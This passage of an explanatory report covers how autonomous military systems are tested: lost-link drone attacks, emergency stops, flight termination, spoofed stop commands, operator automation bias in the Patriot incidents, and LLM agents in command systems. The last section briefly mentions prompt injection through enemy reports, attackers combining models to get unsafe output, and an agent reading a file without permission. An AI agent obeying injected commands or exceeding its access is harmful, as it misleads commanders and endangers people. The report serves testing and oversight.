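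People on the ground cannot tell a fallback from a fault by watching a drone's flight path. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) describes a drone that flew towards the Estonian city of Narva on 1 September and turned back to Russia before crossing the border. Estonia had already activated air defence units and warned the public. The drone could have turned because it was following its planned route, because it lost a signal or because it received a false one. On a test range, engineers can check the drone's internal log, but wreckage may not contain a usable one.

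### Continuing an attack without a link

Jamming has led Ukraine to use AI for the last part of a drone's flight. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that people still fly by hand until neural networks recognise the target and steer the final stretch. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told 24 Канал that drones with some autonomy could complete their missions after Russian jamming cut the link (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026).

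There is a strong military argument for letting a drone continue its attack after losing its link. If every drone turned away, the enemy could protect a headquarters with a jammer, and each drone would still have to come down somewhere with its warhead. Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but a shell lands within a minute or two at a place its crew chose, while a drone may fly for an hour and attack something else.

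The argument against letting a drone continue an attack after losing its link is that the link is the last means of cancelling the attack. Some Ukrainian experts who support autonomy also want to limit it. In InternetUA's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), the military expert Oleksandr Kovalenko said that an operator could fly a drone to the target area and let it search from there if the link failed. But he warned that if a drone flew 200 km on its own, an error could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians. A map can restrict the search. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by a person.

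The lost-communications rule in Senator Schiff's bill would prevent a drone from choosing a new target, but it would not protect the surrendering crew, because the operator had already selected their tank.

The longer the drone flies without a link, the more likely it is that something will happen at the target that would have made an operator cancel the attack, such as civilians arriving. Suppose such events happen about once every 30 minutes. The chance of at least one in *t* minutes is then 1 − exp(−*t*/30). A drone that loses its link 500 m from the target and flies at 25 m/s arrives in 20 seconds, so the chance is about 1%. If it loses its link 200 km away and flies at 40 m/s, it arrives in 83 minutes and the chance is 94%.

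Testers can measure part of this risk by cutting the link at different distances and recording how often the drone hits the selected vehicle, how often it switches to another one, and whether it ever leaves its permitted area. They can also measure how often operators with a working link notice a change at the target and cancel in time. If they rarely do, losing the link makes less difference than critics fear.

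Testers can't get the 30-minute figure from a test range, because it depends on the town, the time of day and the war. Tests also can't determine how much risk to civilians is acceptable to keep a drone working under jamming. A commander could reduce the disagreement with a time limit, such as letting a drone continue only if it is within 20 seconds of a target that an operator has selected. Testers could check that rule by cutting the link when the drone is 19 seconds from the target and again when it is 21 seconds away.

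## Emergency stops and safe shutdown

When the link works, an operator who sees the tank crew climb out can press a stop button. If the button only applies the brakes, the patrol vehicle may stand still and go on firing. If it cuts all power, the gun stops, but the operator also loses the camera and any means of steering a missile already in flight. "Stop" can mean four different actions, and testers have to check each one separately:

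| Action | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop motion | Movement under power | The gun can still fire, and a boat can drift |
| Disarm the weapon | The ability to fire or detonate | The vehicle can still run somebody over |
| End the engagement | The attack on one target | The vehicle may attack another target |
| Switch off the software | All decisions by the AI | The vehicle may keep rolling, and a missile it was guiding flies on |

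If an enemy crew surrenders, the vehicle should lock its gun first, then cancel the approval to fire and apply the brakes. The software should normally shut down last, because it records what happened and may be able to steer a missile already in flight into empty ground. But the software may be the reason for the stop, so the gun lock and brakes have to work without it.

### Safe states for different platforms

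The safe state is the condition a system should reach after a stop. It depends on the platform and its surroundings:

| Platform | Likely safe state | When that state is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle | Stationary, with brakes on and gun locked | It is on a railway crossing or in view of enemy guns |
| Aircraft | Flying to a holding area or landing site, with weapons locked | It is over a town and short of fuel |
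| Boat under tow | Engine off, with all throttle commands blocked | The tow line breaks near rocks or other boats |
| Armed munition in flight | Warhead disarmed, on course for empty ground | No empty ground is within reach |
| Swarm of drones | Weapons locked, with the drones spread out and landing in turn | Some drones never receive the command |

An aircraft cannot just stop in flight, so its designers need a shutdown sequence that ends with it on the ground. A munition is a harder case because it may still contain explosive after it lands. Testers therefore have to check that the warhead is disarmed both before and after impact, since a crash can damage the mechanism that keeps it safe.

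A stop command has to reach every member of a swarm. If each of 50 drones has a 99% chance of receiving it, and the chances are independent, all 50 receive it only 61% of the time. At 99.9% each, the figure is 95%. Sending the command several times helps with random interference, but a drone behind a hill may miss every copy. Drones in a swarm often relay messages to each other, so a drone that switches off its radio as soon as it receives the command could prevent others from receiving it. Testers should place some drones where the operator's signal can reach them only through another drone, then count how many drones in the swarm are still flying or armed after a set time.

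### Two accidents with drone boats

Two US Navy tests in the summer of 2025 went wrong because boats that seemed out of action were still dangerous. In the July test off California, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies hit a stalled boat built by Saronic, Reuters reported.

Stopping did not put the stalled boat in a safe state, because another boat was still heading for it. A test range can reduce this danger by requiring all boats to stop when one stops unexpectedly. Testers can check this rule, first in simulation and then at low speed, by stopping one boat without warning and measuring how far the others travel before stopping. They should also repeat the test with the stopped boat's radio off, since a boat that has lost power cannot announce its position.

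In the other accident, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. Somebody had reportedly mistakenly sent a command that turned on the drone boat's engine. People familiar with the two accidents blamed both software faults and human error, including communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

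The towed boat was on standby, so its engine could still respond to a command. A safer design would require two separate actions to restart the engine, such as turning a key on board and sending a radio command. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges use for equipment that ends an errant flight, has a similar rule for software. It requires at least two independent actions to enter a hazardous state and only one to return to a safe state. To test a towed boat, the team could tie it to a dock, send it every command that might start the engine, and check that the propeller never turns.

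### From the button to the brakes

A stop command passes through several links between the operator and the brakes, and a failure in any of them can defeat it. For the patrol vehicle, the tests could look like this:

| Link | What has to happen | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The vehicle accepts commands only from an authorised station | Replay an old command; use a wrong key and an expired one |
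| Transmission | The radio carries the command across the operating area | Send it from maximum range, from behind a hill and under jamming |
| Receipt | The receiver decodes the command and passes it on | Weaken the signal in steps until the receiver misses a command |
| Independence from the AI computer | The command reaches the brakes and the firing circuit by a separate path | Freeze the AI computer while it is demanding full speed, then unplug it |
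| Actuation | The brakes engage and the firing circuit opens | Stop a fully loaded vehicle on a slope; try to fire into a dummy circuit |
| Confirmation | The operator sees that the vehicle has stopped and the gun is locked | Disconnect the brakes and check that the screen does not report a stop |

The emergency stop's independence from the main computer matters most for an AI system. If the stop command goes through the same computer as the learned controller, it may fail when that computer hangs. The command should go directly from the receiver to the brakes and the firing circuit. A ground vehicle can also have spring-applied brakes that electrical power holds off, so that a loss of power stops the vehicle. Designers should not apply this principle to an aircraft's engine, because a loss of electrical power in flight would then shut down the engine and could crash the aircraft.

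The vehicle's sensors have to confirm that the wheels have stopped, because a message that the station has sent the command shows only that it was sent. A frozen display may also show zero speed while the vehicle is still moving, so the Range Commanders Council requires electronic displays on its safety consoles to show that they are still receiving new data.

Testers have to time the whole chain as well as its parts, because every delay adds to the stopping distance. At 20 m/s, with the same brake delay and dry road as in the boundary example, the vehicle needs 77 m to stop. If the enemy is jamming the link, the stop button has no effect, and the vehicle brakes only after it has received no messages from the operator for a set time. A timeout of 2 s adds 2 × 20 = 40 m, which brings the total to 117 m. The vehicle would then hit a person standing 100 m ahead, whom it would not have reached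 without the timeout delay.

The average delay can be short even when some stop commands are dangerously slow. If 99 commands take 0.3 s to reach the brakes and one takes 4 s, the average is 0.34 s. At 20 m/s, the average delay adds 7 m to the stopping distance, but the slowest command adds 80 m. The test report should therefore give the longest delay, the conditions in which it occurred, and the number of trials.

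### How test ranges end a flight

The most demanding rules for a stop system apply to missiles and uncrewed aircraft on test ranges. Under standard 319 of the Range Commanders Council, a flight termination system must end the vehicle's thrust and keep the debris away from protected areas, and termination must be irrevocable. Terminating an aircraft's flight may mean setting its control surfaces so that it can no longer glide.

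Air Force controllers used such a system to destroy an unarmed Minuteman III missile over the open ocean. The missile, launched from Vandenberg in California, had exceeded its flight limits, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Minuteman III destroyed during test launch*.

No single failure may prevent termination, so the system generally has two complete sets of equipment, each with its own battery, cables and connectors. Passive parts such as antennas are an exception. Where possible, engineers mount the two sets on opposite sides of the vehicle, so damage to one is less likely to reach the other. The system must also work after any other system on the vehicle fails.

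For uncrewed aircraft with an autopilot, the standard requires only one dedicated termination path if the ordinary control link can also end the flight. The dedicated path has priority, and the control link must not be able to override it.

The radio signal must be at least 12 decibels above the minimum for reliable operation, or about 16 times as strong, in 95% of directions around the vehicle. At most test ranges, the equipment may take up to 250 ms from command to termination. In that time, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s travels 50 m. A safety officer who needs three seconds to recognise the problem adds another 600 m, so the range has to set its limits well inside the area it is protecting.

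Testing begins with the components. A typical electronic unit for a single flight goes through ten temperature cycles to expose early faults, then eight more before acceptance. Sample units of the same design go through 24 harsher cycles, typically from −34 °C to 71 °C. Other tests cover vibration, shock and battery life. After installation, engineers repeat many of the checks on a schedule that gets closer to the flight:

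| Latest test before flight | What the team tests |
|---|---|
| Within 180 days | Individual parts such as firing units and fuel valves |
| Within 90 days | Antennas and receivers, installed on the vehicle |
| Within 3 days | The whole system from end to end, on its flight batteries |
| Within 1 hour | The radio link from the range's own transmitter |

In the end-to-end test, a simulator replaces the explosive and measures whether enough energy arrives to set off a real one. The team tests samples of the explosive separately. If somebody later disconnects a cable or lightning strikes, the team has to repeat the end-to-end test. The standard also treats a component's result as an anomaly if it is unlike those of earlier units, even when it is within limits.

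### Why live trials cannot prove the target

The standard requires a predicted reliability of at least 99.9% at 95% confidence. Demonstrating this directly would take 2,995 terminations without a failure, according to the zero-failure formula, and each would normally destroy the vehicle. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, cost $45 million in 1999, so the destroyed aircraft alone would cost about $135 billion.

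The Range Commanders Council therefore treats the target as met if the system complies with its design rules, component tests and pre-flight tests. Engineers must also calculate a predicted reliability from data on the parts. Redundancy makes the calculation much easier. If each of two independent sets fails 3% of the time, both fail together 0.03² = 0.09% of the time, which meets the target. Showing that one set is at least 97% reliable takes 99 failure-free trials, and engineers can run many of these on a bench without destroying anything.

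This depends on the two sets failing independently. Suppose a tenth of each set's failures have a cause that also disables the other, such as a software fault or a fire. Both then fail about 0.37% of the time, nearly four times the permitted rate. The rules on separate batteries and cables and a requirement for independent verification of the software address such shared causes. But the calculation still omits any shared cause that nobody has thought of. The standard partly allows for this by revoking approval for further flights after any in-flight failure until the range's safety office accepts an explanation.

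The patrol vehicle's stop system is easier to test directly, since a successful stop leaves the vehicle intact. In a few days, the team could run the 299 stops needed to show 99% reliability, as long as it varied the conditions enough. To show 99.9%, it would probably have to combine live stops with bench tests and analysis, as the ranges do.

### What happens to the equipment in service

A fielded weapon may lack the stop system that protected people during its tests. Air Force Global Strike Command says crews bring a Minuteman III from an operational base and install a destruct package before a test launch, which implies that missiles on alert do not carry one. Other weapons may keep their stop systems after testing, but a buyer cannot assume this.

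There are good reasons to remove the emergency-stop equipment before fielding. It adds weight, needs regular inspection and may contain explosives. An enemy who can imitate the stop command could also use it to destroy the weapon. But removing the equipment takes away the best-tested means of stopping the weapon and changes the weapon's wiring and balance. The test team therefore needs to repeat the stop tests on the fielded version, using only the controls that soldiers will have.

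### False stops and enemy misuse

A stop system can fail by ignoring a real command or by obeying a false one. On 29 March 1999, a Global Hawk on a test flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California received a termination signal meant for another test more than 250 km away. Norris reported that the aircraft was banking at the time and had briefly lost a carrier signal that normally prevented termination. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* says the aircraft shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a spiral into the desert.

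NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that nothing was wrong with the aircraft, which had received both the arming and destruct commands from a range not involved in its flight. Requiring two commands did not prevent the accident, because both came from the same wrong source. FlightGlobal reported that the signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and that the military coordinated radio frequencies only within each training area. The Air Force changed its flight procedures after the accident.

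The drone's altitude made the overlap more likely. If no hills block the signal, a ground transmitter can reach an aircraft 250 km away once the aircraft is above about 3,700 m. Testing a stop command can therefore endanger somebody else's aircraft. Standard 319 requires covers that contain the signal when a test uses a vehicle's antennas but does not need an open radio link.

Designers can reduce false stops by requiring two receivers to agree, but this makes it easier to miss a real command. Standard 319 allows a design in which either receiver can act on a deliberate command, but both must detect a lost signal before the flight is terminated automatically. If each receiver wrongly detects a loss in one flight in 1,000, and the errors are independent, both do so in one flight in a million. But a banking turn that hides both antennas from the transmitter would make both receivers lose the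 signal at once, so tests should include such turns.

An enemy could also send false stops. To prevent this, the operator's station can attach a code to each command, calculated from a secret key and a message number that never repeats. The vehicle rejects a copy of an old command because its number is out of date. An enemy who sends 1,000 guesses a second needs about 25 days on average to find a valid 32-bit code and about 290 million years to find a valid 64-bit code, unless he steals the key or finds a fault in the software.

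Authentication can also block a genuine stop command, for example when the operator's station has an expired key. The appropriate level of strictness depends on the harm a false stop would do. A ground vehicle that stops needlessly can usually start again, so it might accept a stop from any friendly station in the unit. A command that destroys an aircraft needs stronger protection because nobody can reverse it.

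Jamming is a simpler attack, since it needs no key. If a fielded drone destroyed itself whenever it lost its command link, one jammer could bring down every drone within range. That rule can make sense on a test range near a town, but would often be a poor choice in battle.

### Who holds the off switch

US policy requires that forces be able to deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended ways. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, adds that neither a company nor an adversary may have the capability to disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company could also disable a system with approval, but the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies the condition of prior approval to all three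 actions.

The clause follows a dispute over how far AI companies may limit military use of their products. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people see the memorandum's penalties as a response to a Pentagon legal battle. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the policy to become contract requirements.

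The two demands are compatible, because the operator can have a shutdown switch without the vendor having one. There is a strong case for both. The vendor should not have a switch because soldiers under fire should not lose a system over a contract dispute, and an enemy who broke into the vendor's network could use it. But the demands can conflict in the design. If the operator's stop command passes through the vendor's servers, the vendor can block it, and if the software needs a monthly licence check, the vendor can disable the vehicle by doing nothing.

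Agencies may enforce the clause "through contractual clauses or other means", but a vendor could promise not to use a switch and still leave it in place, so testers can look for the switch itself. They could disconnect the vehicle from all the vendor's services, set its clock past the end of the licence, and check that it still drives and obeys a stop command. They could also give a team of friendly hackers the vendor's own passwords and ask them to disable the vehicle. These tests can find a hidden control but cannot prove that none exists, so inspectors also need access to the code.

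The part about adversaries cannot be taken literally, since an enemy can prevent the use of almost any vehicle by shooting at it. Even stopping, the safest response to jamming, gives the enemy some ability to disable the vehicle. A workable reading would require protection against false commands and a limit on how long jamming can keep the vehicle out of action.

The clause also removes a possible safeguard. The vendor may be the first to learn of a dangerous fault, because it sees results from many customers. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company can no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own. The memorandum defines "AI incident response", but its published text sets no procedure for an urgent recall. If the vendor discovered at noon that its latest update labels buses as tanks at dusk, it would have to reach an official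 with the authority to act, who would have to reach every unit before then. The army can rehearse this with a simulated fault and measure the time from the vendor's first call until the last vehicle has locked its gun.

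## Whether operators can notice a failure and take over

Testers can measure how quickly a vehicle's brakes engage after the operator presses the stop button, but much of the delay may come before she presses it. She first has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and decide to act. After pressing the button, she has to confirm that it worked. If this takes longer than the vehicle takes to do harm, she can't prevent the harm, even with a reliable button.

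### The time available

Suppose the armed patrol vehicle shows its operator each tank it finds and fires 15 seconds later unless she cancels. One evening it labels a bus as a tank. With invented times, the steps might go like this:

| Step | What the operator does | Typical time | Slow time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Looks at the right screen and sees the report | 4 s | 10 s |
| Understanding | Recognises that the "tank" is a bus | 3 s | 7 s |
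| Deciding | Makes up her mind to cancel | 2 s | 5 s |
| Acting | Presses the button, and the command locks the gun | 1 s | 2 s |
| Confirming | Checks that the gun is locked | 1 s | 3 s |
| Total | | 11 s | 27 s |

In the typical case, the gun locks after 10 seconds. The operator knows a second later whether the command worked, so she has four seconds left to try again. In the slow case, the gun locks after 24 seconds, nine seconds after the vehicle fires at the bus.

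If each of the four steps before the gun locks were slow in one case in ten, independently of the others, all four would be slow in only one case in 10,000. But a blurred image makes it harder both to recognise the bus and to decide, so slow steps tend to occur together. Testers therefore need to time the whole sequence in every trial and report how often the gun locked within 15 seconds.

The army could extend the delay to 30 seconds, at the risk that a real tank fires first. It could also make the vehicle wait for approval, so that it doesn't fire while the operator is looking elsewhere. Requiring approval helps with only one form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy warrants. It helps with errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system gave no warning, but she can still make an error of commission by following the system's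 wrong advice, for example by approving the shot at the bus.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. An operator must authorise each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March, a Patriot crew in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was descending towards its base. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's identification transponder did not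 reply, probably because its power supply had failed without any warning to the aircrew.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and little information that could have contradicted the computer's classification of the Tornado. The crew's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture, and they had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

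American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command blamed the transponder and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the training. These findings can both be true, because a crew can follow its rules and training and still shoot down an ally.

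On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot. According to the official summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and their reports made all of them more confident that it was one. The centre then ordered the launch.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account of that order. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on its review of the incidents. He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so they could check again before firing. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available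 launcher fired, and the missile's seeker found the F/A-18. If this is right, testers could have exposed the danger beforehand by asking the officer what the order would do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, listed Patriot's main shortfalls as poor identification equipment, poor information sharing and largely automatic operation. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false detections alongside the nine real missiles.

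The board recommended repairing the identification system and giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. British recommendations included checking each aircraft's transponder after take-off and making the cockpit warning respond to every kind of transponder failure.

The Army later added checks before firing and trained crews to question the system's classifications. But according to Hawley, the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

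Operators can also be slow to decide and act. When the US Navy shot down one of its own jets over the Red Sea in December 2024, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

### Experiments on automation bias and takeover

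*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

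The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to include people who kept an answer that already agreed with the advice.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description was unrelated to the advice's accuracy. Kahn and colleagues nonetheless regard the difference as a sign of well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a system's actual reliability. Like the cadets, crews may trust a system because of a favorable test report, even in conditions the report does not cover.

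The experiment did not test errors of omission. The cadets also looked at the aircraft before they received any advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification from the start, so a crew may do worse than the cadets did.

Experienced operators may intervene later than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. They timed each intervention relative to the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, who gave the robot more time to recover. The study included only five experts, but testers should still include experienced crews, because waiting to see whether an armed vehicle corrects itself could be dangerous.

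### What the manual asks testers to measure

The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers requires them to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions throughout its operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope. Testers must also assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to prevent unintended results, and examine users' confidence in the system and the instructions they receive.

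The manual sets no time limits or pass marks for any of this. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature". A test team could turn the requirements into three tests for the patrol vehicle:

- **Prediction:** Pause the simulator at random moments and ask the operator what the vehicle will do in the next ten seconds. Include mode changes like the one in Hawley's account.
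- **Leaving the envelope:** Turn off the vehicle's own warning and slowly reduce visibility below the 1 km limit. Record how long the operator goes on relying on its reports.
- **Calibrated trust:** Ask how likely each label is to be right, then compare the answers with the classifier's accuracy. An operator who expects 95% in all weather is about right on a clear day, when the classifier in the earlier example scored 98%, but far too trusting in dust, when it scored 40%.

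Questionnaires alone cannot show whether operators will notice a failure. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people supervising ground and air vehicles rated their awareness higher when vibration cues replaced or supplemented a visual display, and their workload did not increase. That is a good reason to try vibration alerts, but an operator can feel well aware of the situation and still miss a fault.

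### A trial with unannounced faults

Operators who know that a fault is coming will look for it. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator in which the automated steering silently headed for a motorcyclist in every automated trial. They moved the motorcyclist between trials so that drivers could not learn the position. This suited their study of how drivers experience control, but a test of vigilance also needs long periods without a fault. For the patrol vehicle, the trial could work like this:

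1. Thirty soldiers with the normal training each supervise four simulated vehicles for a four-hour shift. They also answer the radio and write reports, as they would on a mission.
2. The soldiers know that faults may occur, but not when or how many. Most shifts contain one or two, often after hours of quiet, and some contain none.
3. The faults include a bus labelled as a tank, a frozen video and a vehicle heading for its boundary. Some trigger no alarm.
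4. The team also includes odd but correct behaviour, such as a detour around a hole, to see how often soldiers intervene needlessly.
5. In some shifts, two vehicles fail at once.
6. The clock starts when the fault begins, even if an alarm sounds later. Eye tracking helps show when the soldier looked at the right screen, and the vehicle's log shows when the gun locked.
7. The team replays each scenario without an operator to find out which faults would have caused harm.

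Each additional vehicle leaves the operator less attention for the others. *FleetScape* (2026) describes fan-out, an estimate of how many drones one person can control, based on how long each drone is active and how long the person spends interacting with it. If each patrol vehicle needs 12 seconds of attention every minute, one operator can just keep up with five. But when a fault occurs, she will usually be in the middle of a task with another vehicle. If she finishes that task first, she starts six seconds late on average, so the gun locks after 16 seconds instead of 10, one second too late to save the bus. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) also discusses the burden of switching between vehicles, which would add to the delay.

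If 24 of 30 soldiers stop their first dangerous fault, the measured rate is 80%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. Giving each soldier ten faults would produce more data, but only the first would be a real surprise.

### When an operator improves the result

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that many military systems depend on people to correct the machine's errors, but testers seldom check whether people can do so. It adds that a person may overrule a correct decision. In its example, an AI that is 95% reliable may do worse in practice than one that is 90% reliable if operators struggle to correct the more reliable AI's errors.

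A simple formula shows how this can happen. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, and the operator catches a share *c* of its errors but overrules a share *w* of its correct decisions, then:

share of right outcomes = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

An operator who catches 60% of errors and overrules 2% of correct decisions raises a 95% reliable AI to 96.1%. The same operator lowers a 99% reliable AI to 97.6%, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overrule. The operator may still be worth having, because wrongly firing on a bus is worse than failing to fire on a tank. In this example, it has to be at least 3.3 times as harmful.

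Supporters of human oversight can argue that people use information the machine lacks and can pause when something looks odd. A pause would probably have saved the Tornado, and the cadets' results suggest that some military users resist bad advice fairly well.

Hawley is more pessimistic after 35 years of work with Patriot. He argues that people are very poor at watching a system for hours and then intervening in seconds, and that with a badly trained crew, Patriot becomes a "de facto fully automated system". Better AI may make this worse. According to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

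Closer human control can also fail. After the F/A-18 was lost, Patriot units needed the Air Force's approval for every shot, which often takes too long against a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight and that, luckily, no more missiles came. He supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

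Oversight is therefore more credible when the operator has minutes and her own sources of information than when she has seconds and only the AI's label. For a particular system, these measurements would show whether it works:

- the share of dangerous faults that operators stop before harm occurs, late in a quiet shift and with the full number of vehicles
- the share of correct actions they cancel
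- the change in both figures when operators see only the AI's label, without the camera image or other independent information
- the total harm in the same scenarios with and without an operator, including harm from enemies that the system failed to stop in time

If operators stop nearly all wrong shots when watching one vehicle but only half when watching four, the army should assign fewer vehicles to each operator. If they stop few wrong shots even when watching one, officials should approve the vehicle only for uses they would accept with nobody watching.

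## Language models and agents in command systems

An operator can check the label "tank" against the camera image in a few seconds, but a staff officer who receives a plan for moving 40 vehicles overnight has no such picture to compare it with. Armed forces are now buying software that helps produce such plans. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but its manual for operational testers excludes generative AI and so gives them little help with testing language models.

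A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it work towards a goal over many steps. The agent can search databases, run calculations, change records, keep notes and pass tasks to other agents.

### Why agents are harder to test

The patrol vehicle's classifier receives images from a known camera, whereas a planning agent receives orders and reports in ordinary language and then chooses which other sources to consult. Testers therefore can't list the agent's inputs in advance. If the agent consults different sources in wet and dry weather, testers also can't easily tell whether the weather or the sources changed the plan. An enemy who can get text into a report could include a command to the agent, and a check on the report's format would not catch it.

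Test plans usually sort situations into groups and try an example from each. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, show how this can go wrong. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and also moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester might try only the first.

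The same agent can give two staffs different plans for the same problem, and both plans may be reasonable. Errors can build up from step to step. If each of 50 steps is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole chain is right only about 60% of the time. A later step may catch a misread map reference, or may use it to calculate distances, fuel and arrival times. Testers have to examine the whole sequence, because an agent can reach a good plan after opening a file it had no permission to read.

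An agent that keeps notes may behave differently from one month to the next even if nobody updates its software, so nothing triggers a regression test. In one scenario, an agent maintains a naval task group's map of nearby ships. At the change of watch, it passes on its own guesses along with real sightings, and the incoming officer cannot tell them apart.

Agents working together can fail even if each one works well. One may plan fuel, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, each with different assumptions about where the units are. The contradiction appears only when somebody combines the plans. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, but less than 3% of the time from either model alone.

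### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices, mainly from American, British and NATO documents, and interviewed a dozen experts. They found that these practices rest on eight assumptions, for example that repeated trials come from a stable process, and that agents weaken all eight. A test team could therefore have good results and still lack a sound argument that the fielded agent will behave like the tested one. They propose replacing a broad claim about the whole system with ten narrower ones:

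| Subject | Claim | What testers need to show |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Mission envelope | The agent can be trusted with a stated role in a stated context |
| Specification | Correct steps | Graders can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable |
| Specification | Enforced limits | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect |
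| Stability | Detection | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation |
| Stability | Diagnosis | They can find the cause and judge whether the change was justified |
| Stability | Correction | A correction reaches everything that depends on the old information in time |
| Several agents | Composition | Testers have measured how the group behaves differently from its members, and why |
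| Several agents | Interfaces | They can observe and test the messages between agents |
| Several agents | Error tracing | They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread |
| Several agents | Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group |

Nobody has yet tried the full list on a command system. Richard and colleagues inferred the problems from how agents and test methods work, and many of the methods they suggest are new and unproven in this setting. They call human supervision the largest gap but largely do not assess it.

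The mission envelope is based on an idea from self-driving cars. A carmaker might declare that its system works on motorways, in light rain and at up to 100 km/h, then test a sample of those conditions. A command setting is harder to describe this way because the enemy is trying to change it. A car can also measure its speed and detect rain, but no instrument can confirm that an enemy brigade is at its reported location.

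The goal is also harder to specify. A self-driving car's destination stays fixed until a passenger changes it, but a planning agent is supposed to change priorities as the battle develops. If the agent moves fuel from one battalion to another, testers can't tell from the output alone whether it responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent.

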